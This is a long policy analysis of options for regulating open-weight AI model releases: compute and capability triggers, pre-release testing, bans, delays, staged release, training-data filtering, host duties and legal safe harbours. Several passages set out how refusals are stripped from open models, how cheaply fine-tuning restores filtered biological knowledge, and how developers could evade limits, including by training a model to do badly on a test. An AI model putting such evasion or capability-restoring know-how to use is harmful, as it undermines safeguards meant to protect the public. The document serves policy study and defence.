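The ministry took almost a year to finalize the revision it proposed in December 2022, and about six and a half months for the one it proposed in January 2025. At the same pace, the AI items would become final between about May and October 2027. But this estimate rests on only two cases, and officials could move faster if a dangerous release alarmed them.

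The Dacheng lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that they now mainly want clearer instructions on how to comply. For open-weight developers, the most important instruction would be a definition of open source, which the announcement's main text doesn't give. DeepSeek's models, released under the permissive MIT licence, should qualify if publishing the weights is enough. 南风窗 assumes that Kimi K3 also counts as open source, but an official who read the term strictly could disagree because K3's licence sets conditions for large hosts. Moonshot's next model would then need an ordinary export licence, unless the company stopped charging those hosts.

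## Designing a limit on the release itself

A government that wants to limit open-weight releases has to decide which models the limit covers, how to test them, and what happens to a model that fails. The rule for which models are covered, called the trigger, has to work before anyone knows how dangerous a model is, so governments often base it on something easy to measure, such as training compute.

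### Which models the limit covers

A trigger set at 10^26 FLOP of training compute could miss a dangerous model. In a hypothetical case, a research group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion letters of genetic sequence, including viruses that infect people, and the model can suggest changes that would make a virus spread more easily. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the trigger.

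The other model is Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organisations tested Inkling and found no ability that would meaningfully add to the risk already posed by existing open models.

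| Trigger | Virus model | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered if its training used more than about 41 trillion tokens |
| 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Just under the line | Does not apply |
| 2 trillion parameters | Not covered | Not covered |
| 500 billion parameters (invented for comparison) | Not covered | Covered |
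| Ten most capable models in the world | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Test of hacking ability | Not covered | Tested, and passes |
| Test of biological ability | Covered, if the test suits this kind of model | Tested, and passes |

Training compute is a useful measure because developers can calculate it in advance and plan for the rule. But they keep finding ways, such as distillation, to reach the same ability with less compute. The lower threshold for biological models comes from an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report such models to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate threshold helps with specialised models that officials have thought of, though the virus model would fall just below this one.

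Parameter counts are an even worse guide. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Kimi K2, which has about eight times as many parameters, scored about the same.

A trigger based on rank, like the top-ten test in China's draft, covers the same number of models however capable they are. If all of the top ten can break into networks, the eleventh probably can too, but the rule doesn't cover it. If none can, the rule burdens ten developers without reducing that risk.

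A trigger based on tested capability comes closest to measuring the actual danger. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses this kind of trigger. Under the order, officials must build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense. The test also covers only hacking, so it would miss the virus model.

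A capability trigger is also circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule requires a test. The practical answer is to use a low compute threshold and a list of sensitive kinds of training data to decide which models get a short first test. Only models that do well on it would get the full test.

Even an accurate capability test is not enough to decide whether a model should be released. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls a capability threshold an incomplete rule because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment. Withholding a model achieves much less if criminals can already download one that is as good.

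The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. This approach suits duties that apply to a whole company, such as keeping unreleased weights secure. But a release limit that applied only to large developers would miss the research group with the virus model and any start-up that made a dangerous model cheaply.

### The European Union's compute line

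The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in China's draft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

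The Act exempts open-source models below the line from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators. Above the line, the developer loses that exemption and must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would be above the line if Alibaba trained it on as much text as earlier Qwen models, since that would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

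The Commission's guidelines also define what counts as open source, which China's draft doesn't. A licence doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to reach a separate agreement, so Kimi K3's licence alone would disqualify it from the exemption.

The Act doesn't require approval before release. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which works for an API but does little about weights that people have already downloaded. Some of the Act's duties also fit open models badly. A developer can't report incidents it never hears about, and it has no reason to protect weights from theft once anyone may download them.

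The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes an American proposal for mandatory testing and incident reports as close to what Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". Europe is therefore a better example of how to write a compute trigger than of a settled system.

### Who runs the test, and for how long

Developers know their models best and can test them during training, but they also decide whether to believe an inconvenient result. When OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, it judged the results by its own framework, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Thinking Machines used outside testers for part of its testing, including Scale AI, which looked for general misuse, and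 FAR.AI, which tested biological, chemical and hacking abilities. But the company chose the testers and made the final decision.

A government can use classified knowledge of weapons and attacks to test a model, and it doesn't profit from the release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation.

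The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a requirement works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose CAISI can test four models a month and developers submit five. Under OpenAI's plan, about one model in five would eventually be released untested. If developers instead had to wait for an answer, six models would be in the queue after six months, and a new submission would wait six weeks for its test to start. The deadline rule therefore determines whether an understaffed agency exposes the public to untested models or delays developers' releases.

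The length of a review is as disputed as the power it carries. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft of Trump's order allowed the government up to 90 days, some in industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30. If a model's revenue halves every four months and the developer can sell nothing during the review, a 90-day review costs the developer about 41% of the model's lifetime revenue, a 30-day review about 16%, and a 14-day review about 8%. The 30 days run before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

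Reviews can also restrict the developer's own staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that under the resulting framework, employees have limited access to a model during the review, and companies must log who uses it. Officials asked for models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems the test finds. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post, objects to delays that stop only public release, because a developer that keeps using the model internally widens the gap between what it has and what everyone else has.

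### Testing what others could turn the model into

Testing only the version the developer plans to publish is not enough, because users can remove its refusals. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss that don't refuse requests appeared after its release. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that these copies did no better than existing open models on biological, chemical and hacking tasks.

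OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss went beyond removing refusals by also training the model for dangerous tasks. Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, and the training shows what a skilled group could add. For a model near the danger threshold, a regulator should require the harder test and specify how much computing power testers may use, because developers could otherwise pass by making a weak attempt.

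Even a thorough pre-release test goes out of date, because people find new ways to improve old weights. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, released the previous September, on 1,000 worked examples, and it became much better at competition mathematics. A developer that keeps its weights private can test again and withdraw the model, but openly released weights can't be recalled, so their test has to leave a margin for methods that don't exist yet.

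The regulator also has to decide which test result blocks a release. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, but this standard gets looser with every strong open model released. A fixed standard avoids this problem, and might block any model that, after fine-tuning, can break into a defended test network without human help.

Testers need many attempts to show that a model meets a fixed standard. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 attempts without a success, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. That would cost about $14,000 at $46 per attempt, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for one long attempt with GLM-5.2. Tests that measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory cost far more, so regulators will have to accept more uncertainty about biology than about hacking.

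### Bans and licences

A ban forbids publishing the weights of any model that fails the test. The developer loses all revenue that depends on the download, including licence fees from hosts, but can usually still sell access through an API. In July 2026, Lambert wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that the American government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GLM-5.2 within six months. Z.ai, Moonshot and others have since published stronger open models, and by early December the government had not acted.

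Lambert argues that a ban fails unless China bans the same models, because criminals can easily use models that law-abiding American companies can't. A ban on publication by American developers at least keeps their own model weights from becoming public.

Under a licensing system, the developer must apply for permission before releasing a model. Officials can review each model and attach conditions, but the developer doesn't know when or how they will decide. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should have free-speech protections built in, even though courts haven't decided whether weights are speech. Deadlines and quick access to a court would also reduce the developer's uncertainty.

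Trump's June order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, so Congress would have to create it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. None overrides stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators had discussed a similar blocking power in September, but their draft would have overridden state laws.

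### Fixed delays and staged release

A fixed delay sets a date after which the developer may publish the weights. In the best-known early example, OpenAI voluntarily released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model.

Commey gives a formula for whether such a wait helps. Suppose defenders finish protecting themselves at a rate of *μ* a year, attackers find an equally good model elsewhere at a rate of *λ* a year, and the delay lasts *τ* years. The probability that a given defender finishes before attackers have the ability from any source is

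*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before the attackers find a substitute if the delay never ends. The rest of the formula lowers that chance for a delay that ends. The table assumes that attackers need six months on average to find a substitute (*λ* = 2).

| Average time a defender needs | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
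|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 months | 32% | 43% | 49% |
| 2 years | 9% | 14% | 18% |

Fast defenders gain almost nothing from a delay of more than three months, and slow defenders usually lose the race however long the delay lasts. In the middle row, doubling the delay from six months to twelve adds only six percentage points. The formula assumes that both sides are as likely to finish in any week as in any other, which is unrealistic when a single open release can supply every attacker on the same day.

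Commey also compares delay with permanent control and immediate release. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with ordinary safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. So no single policy is best under all reasonable assumptions. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities.

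In a staged release, the developer uses the time before opening the weights to learn from more limited access. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with API access for a few users, moves to monitored access for everyone, and ends with open weights. It would add hosted fine-tuning between the last two stages, letting customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider could still watch for misuse and close accounts. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

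Staging costs the developer relatively little because it can sell access from the start. The risk for everyone else is that the last stage never comes. Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically end in publication, and it hasn't yet specified what evidence would justify moving from one to the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered system of this kind. Commey would tie each step to completed work, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date. That is better for safety, but a developer can't plan around milestones that depend on other people. A regulator could set a latest date for each step and allow it sooner if the repairs are finished.

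### Publishing a version without the dangerous ability

A developer can also publish a weaker version of the model. The most promising method is to remove dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns their contents. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, which Thinking Machines cites, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats and left their models' other abilities intact. The models also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt.

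Developers have to filter training data before training, when they don't yet know whether the model will be dangerous. If a test later shows that it is, they have to pay to repeat much of the training. They could instead train the finished model further to remove the dangerous knowledge, which is cheaper but usually easier to reverse. Filtering suits biology, where much of the danger lies in specific protocols and results. It is less likely to work for hacking, because the knowledge a model needs to repair programs also helps it find their flaws.

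### How developers and others could get round a limit

A developer could evade the limit by splitting a release. It could publish a harmless model that passes the test, and later a small add-on file that restores the missing ability. It could also publish a half-trained model below the compute threshold and let a partner finish the training. To prevent this, a regulator would have to test together everything that a developer and its affiliates publish for the same model, and add up the compute they use. Those rules wouldn't cover unaffiliated people who modify the model. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than most fine-tuning needs.

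A company could have a foreign affiliate post the weights, but sending it unpublished weights may itself require an export licence. Developers can also exclude a market through licence terms alone, as Meta did when it withheld the rights to use the Llama 3.2 models that process images from people and companies based in the EU. Foreign developers have little reason to join a voluntary scheme. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

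Model weights shared with a limited group can leak. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A year later, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, the French developer, leaked one of its unreleased models. Staged release is safer when testers work on the developer's computers, though Lambert notes that outsiders still obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos during a very limited private trial.

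| Consequence | Likely evasion | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A foreign affiliate publishes, or someone leaks the weights | Hosts and criminals run copies of banned models |
| Licence | Developers train the model to do badly on the test | Officials approve nearly everything, or the queue keeps growing |
| Fixed delay | Early copies leak | An equal model appears first, or repairs don't speed up during the wait |
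| Staged release | Testers pass on the weights, or the developer stops at the API | Defenders barely use their early access, or no stage has an end date |
| Weaker version | An add-on restores the ability | Outsiders restore it for a few thousand dollars |

### Waiting for the closed frontier

Another kind of rule would let a developer publish weights once closed models with comparable abilities have been available, and defended against, for a set time. Nobody has yet enacted such a rule, but the NTIA suggested part of it in 2024. It recommended auditing closed models that exceed the best open ones, because closed models are a good guide to what open ones will later do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats the closed developers' lead of about six months as time to warn people and prepare, but doesn't propose a legal rule.

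This rule is attractive because most developers would wait very little. If it requires a gap of *D* months after the closed model's release, and the open equivalent would otherwise be released after *L* months, the developer waits *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is larger. With *D* at six and a lag of four to seven months, the wait is at most two months. A developer would wait longer only if it caught up in under four months, which is unusual.

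The rule's effect depends heavily on when the waiting period starts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public, and Z.ai published the nearly equal GLM-5.3 in August. If a six-month waiting period had started when the defenders got access, Z.ai would have had to wait until October. If it had started only with public access, Anthropic could have kept GLM-5.3 off the market by not selling Mythos Preview. The waiting period should therefore start when defenders first get the ability, and a regulator should decide that date.

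Regulatory capture is a stronger concern here than with most limits, because this rule would legally keep open developers permanently behind the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes that result, although it accepts that risks are better understood behind the frontier than at it. OpenAI says that most open models compete on cost, control and speed anyway. If so, the rule would do little harm, but OpenAI also profits when open models stay behind.

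The rule also has nothing to measure when an open developer is the first to reach an ability, as with the virus model. Such a model would need a separate test. A requirement that people have "defended against" an ability is even harder to verify. Although a regulator can count repaired browsers, nobody can certify that the world is defended against an engineered virus. Under pressure to allow a release, officials might accept a defense plan that nobody has carried out. For biology, blocking the ability itself would be more honest than setting a waiting period.

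### A start-up with a strong cyber model

Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes a 30-billion-parameter open model until it can build complete attacks on common software. A release limit based on compute, parameter count or company size would not cover the model, but one based on a test of hacking ability would.

Without a limit, the start-up's revenue would begin at $10 million a month and fall steadily, halving every four months, for a lifetime total of $57.7 million. As before, 30% of the revenue depends on the download. Serving customers costs three quarters of revenue, roughly the same share as at Z.ai. The start-up has $15 million in cash and spends $6 million a month on staff and research. All the start-up's figures are invented.

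| Rule | Lifetime revenue lost | Cash after three months |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | $2.9 million |
| Permanent ban on publishing weights, API allowed | $17.3 million (30%) | $1.1 million |
| Three-month hold on everything | $23.4 million (41%) | None: it runs out after two and a half months |
| Three-month hold on weights, API allowed | $7.0 million (12%) | $1.1 million |

The complete hold costs more than a permanent ban on publishing the weights, and it would put the company out of business unless investors stepped in. But the ban would cost more if over about 15% of API revenue came from customers who were there because the weights are open, which is probably the case for an unknown start-up.

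The complete hold is also bad for safety, because it keeps the model from people who would use it to find and fix flaws. If API sales are allowed, defenders can start on the first day, while the start-up watches for attackers and closes their accounts. It will miss some attackers, and its filters will refuse some legitimate work, as commercial services' filters did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with records that officials can check afterwards.

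The ban keeps these weights from criminals for good, but the benefit lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If that takes about six months, the ban gives three more months of protection than the hold and costs the start-up an extra $10.3 million. A government might accept that cost if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the danger is that the model finds software flaws that defenders can repair, the three-month hold with API sales is the better rule, provided it ends early if an equally capable model becomes public.

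When the three months are over, officials may want more time. If defenders close half of the remaining openings every six months, they would close another 11% of what is left in a fourth month, and that month would cost the start-up about $1.6 million. Officials should have to show which repairs are still under way before they impose the extra month.

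## Reducing the danger while leaving release free

A release limit reduces the developer's revenue for as long as it lasts and achieves little once a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. Several other measures leave developers free to publish their weights. They act on the training text, the computers that run large models, the software that attackers target, or the incentives that developers face.

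### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Anyone with a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If the developer filtered dangerous text out of the training data, an attacker has much less to recover.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text each, and varied how much of the text they filtered. They had another model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, and the filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked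 the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

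The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly broke a rival safeguard. This matters for open models because honest customers often fine-tune them.

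Filtering the training text is cheap for the developer. It took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $11,500 at $4 an hour per chip. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as the training itself. That share should be smaller for a larger model, because training takes more computing while filtering the same text takes the same amount. Beam, the American open model, uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so the same filter would add about 0.25% to the computing needed to train it.

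The developer can still publish the weights and sell everything it sold before, though some customers get a worse product. A vaccine company, for example, may want the virology that the filter removed. Developers have still been slow to adopt strict filters. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, but postponed filtering for specific dangers until future models.

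### How cheaply an attacker can undo the filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about ten hours on a single chip and costs about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the real obstacle, since the test questions and the documents behind them cost more than $200,000 to produce.

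The obstacle largely disappears for models that learn from biological sequences. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the data. Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, for at most about $80 even in the largest model. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to write training data.

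Other researchers have tried to make the gap in a model's knowledge harder to fill. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also trained the model to do badly on some of the removed documents. They added one such training step for every 50 ordinary ones. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to match the unfiltered model on medical text. The multiple was only three in their smallest model, so the method seems to work better in larger models.

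In absolute terms, however, the number of tokens the attacker needed rose from 0.1 million to 2.1 million. One H100 could process that many in about 40 seconds at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume. It would also be wrong to multiply the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* by 20, because the two experiments used different models and different definitions of recovery.

Filtering training data more finely helps a little. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words or parts of words, because harmless documents often contain a few unwanted ones. Glarou and Jaggi found that this method roughly doubled the fine-tuning an attacker needed in their largest model.

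### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text, but works poorly for general tendencies, such as writing insults, that a model can pick up from almost any part of it. The details of how to alter a particular virus are precise facts that appear in few places, so filtering should work for them.

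Skill at hacking comes largely from skill at programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits large training datasets with making AI systems particularly good at finding flaws in publicly available code. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove much of the code from its training data, and would lose the programmers who are now many open developers' best customers. Real attack data is already scarce, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out, so there is less specialised text to remove. A model can also practise on test computers and learn within seconds whether an attack worked, whereas a virus has to be tested in a laboratory.

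The same paper argues that defenders need models that can attack, because they have to find flaws before criminals do. Few defenders have a comparable need for a model that can design a more infectious virus.

Even in biology, filtering the training data fails when the attacker puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied that information. An attacker who has already found the right papers gains less from a model, though the model could still help interpret them.

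That attacker would also need materials and a laboratory. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes these, practical skill, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders as the hard limits on biological misuse. Screening works whichever model the customer used, filtered or not.

### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

A government could require hosts to do the checking that a developer gives up when it publishes weights. Hosts would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They would also have to look for signs of an attack in customers' requests and close abusive accounts.

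This would cover most use of the largest models, because even a criminal gang would probably buy access from a host or rent the chips. Attackers have used hosts for smaller models too. LameHug, the malware found in Ukraine, used Qwen through Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could in principle have noticed the requests and cut off the account.

The duty has to differ between hosts and cloud providers. A host that sells access by the token can read the requests, but a cloud provider that rents out chips usually can't see what customers run on them, so it can do little more than check who they are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Most attackers would run a finished model rather than train one, so they would have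 escaped the report but not the identity check.

Watching for abuse is difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose a host has 1 million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its software catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends half an hour on each flag, one round of checks would cost about $300,000.

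The host could instead screen only customers who let a model work unattended on security tasks for hours. If there are 10,000 of these, including 80 of the criminals, the same software flags 72 criminals and 99 innocent customers. It misses 18 criminals that it would otherwise have caught, but the number of flagged customers becomes manageable. These numbers are invented, and real software would probably be less accurate, because security staff and attackers ask for much the same things.

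Hosts would pay for this and pass on what they could to customers. Competition keeps their margins thin, so a fixed cost would hurt a small host more than Amazon or Microsoft. The developer would pay little directly, but it could lose customers who chose an open model because they didn't want anyone reading their requests. Those customers who can afford the hardware would move to their own machines.

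Even without a new law, some developers could require hosts to check their customers. Kimi K3's licence already requires large hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which could include this requirement. A developer that uses the MIT licence has no such agreement with hosts.

Sites that distribute weights could also remove models altered for crime. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Removing these models would make them harder for unskilled criminals to find, although copies would survive elsewhere.

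None of this applies to a small model run on a private computer, and criminals can also use a host in a country without the duty. Checks can also be slow or impossible to do well. Khawam recalls that in June, Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time. A name and a payment record are easier to check, but criminals can buy both.

### Early access for defenders

If defenders get a capable model before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix flaws. The developer remains free to publish, but chooses to give some people access first. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Z.ai first had selected security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and opened the API, and finally published the weights.

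A wait as short as Z.ai's two weeks is a small burden for the developer. The burden on defenders is larger, because they have to check each reported flaw, write the fix and get it to users.

Repair is likely to be the bottleneck. Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws, which shows how fast a model can find them. Suppose maintainers can repair 1,500 a month. After three months they would have repaired 4,500, leaving more than 5,500 open. Another three months would bring the total repaired to 9,000, but twice as many people could repair that many in the first three months. Many important programs depend on volunteers, so paying for help with repairs could do as much as a longer delay, at no cost to the developer.

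Attackers can also work backwards from a published repair, as the Firefox experiment showed. An early-access programme that ends when programmers finish the repair therefore leaves users exposed until they install it.

It isn't clear which model to give defenders early. A foreign company might not want to send private code to Z.ai's servers, and China's draft export rules would make it hard to get the weights of a restricted model early. Maintainers of open-source programs have less reason to worry about sharing their code, because anyone can already read it.

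Most defenders would gain more from access to the best closed models. Defenders who get the closed model on its first day have the whole lag of four to seven months to work with, instead of two weeks. American defenders could get this access from American companies without Beijing's help. Choosing who qualifies is difficult. If the list is short, as it was for Glasswing, most software companies get nothing, but a long list is likely to include someone who leaks or misuses the access.

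Researchers are working on a way to give defenders an ability that the published model lacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that confines chosen knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer can then erase. The developer could publish the version without that knowledge and keep the full one for verified users. In tests on Wikipedia text, the method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Hacking is a problem for this method, as it is for filtering, because the skill is hard to separate from programming.

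### Protecting developers from lawsuits

A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who meet certain conditions won't face a particular penalty. For open models, the penalty is usually a lawsuit over harm that someone else does with the weights. A developer would be protected if it tested the model, including versions fine-tuned for misuse, and documented the results.

Ohio has had a similar law for computer security since 2018, which gives companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data. This kind of law appeals to open developers because it defines in advance what counts as enough care. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the government shouldn't make developers "indefinitely liable" for what unknown third parties build.

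The safe harbour would lead developers to test more only if its protection were worth having. Under ordinary American law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, and the claim often fails if a criminal deliberately misused the model. Unless a legislature first makes developers more clearly liable, the safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits they would mostly win anyway. It would still reassure investors, which would help start-ups that struggle to raise money.

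The protection would leave some victims without compensation. If nobody can find the hacker and the law shields the developer, a hospital that lost its records has nobody to sue. In its comments on OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology calls for liability for severe harms as a backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor". Developers might also run only the required tests, even if they suspected a danger that those tests didn't cover. A better law would withdraw the protection from a developer that concealed a result or ignored a known problem, and would require regular updates to the tests.

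No one has measured whether such a law makes AI developers more careful. The law would also have little effect on a foreign developer with no American assets, because a court judgment against the developer would be hard to collect.

### The Manhattan Institute's trade

On 23 October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a safe harbour that would protect developers from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. The leading closed developers would get the protection they have asked Congress for, in return for open weights.

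A company that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, writing for the institute, call this a pact with two sides, one for security and one for competition. The companies could share information about attacks, and the public would get American models that any host could run, from Amazon to small specialists. The leading companies don't now publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

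The cost to the companies would depend on the schedule. If a model's revenue halves every four months, 35% of its lifetime revenue is still to come after six months, and 13% after a year. A company that published each model a year after launch would put at most 13% of that model's lifetime revenue at risk, though the free model might also take customers from its newer ones.

The release schedule also affects safety. Open rivals usually catch up within four to seven months, at least in hacking, so a year-old model would add little to what criminals can already download. It would also compete poorly with the newest Qwen or Kimi. Releasing after three months would give customers a much better model, but criminals would get it before anyone else released an equal, so the independent evaluation would have to catch the dangerous cases.

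There is some evidence that the companies need legal help. An article on Just Security reports that in-house lawyers don't find the law clear enough to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Hosts that wanted to warn each other about abusive customers could have the same problem.

Critics doubt that the companies need a broad exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. A company can, for instance, ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. In 2015 Congress also exempted competitors that share information about cyber threats. If existing law already allows enough cooperation, a company has no reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's conditions in exchange for an exemption.

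Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies want a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, which goes well beyond sharing information about attacks. Felstead (2025) lists restrictions on output among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation on safety, and a joint slowdown is hard to distinguish from such a restriction. The conflict would be smaller if Congress protected only the exchange of information about flaws, abusive accounts and distillation.

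The trade would also partly undo the protection it gives the companies. They want to stop rivals from copying their models through the API, but in return they would publish weights that the same rivals could study and train on directly. An old model gives a rival less to copy, which is another reason to expect the companies to insist on a long delay.

### Public money for safer open models

Governments can also pay for open models they consider safer. Hedlin wants the US government to make an advance market commitment, a promise to pay for a product if someone develops it to a stated standard. In 2009, donors promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. For open models, the standard would cover performance and safety, and the government would pay on delivery without taking shares in the company.

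Hedlin thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars. Twenty billion is more than 40 times what Z.ai spent on research and development in 2025. He also proposes that federal agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to adapt a model or run it themselves, and that the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative be expanded. Taxpayers would pay for this, and American open developers would get the revenue they now lose by giving their weights away.

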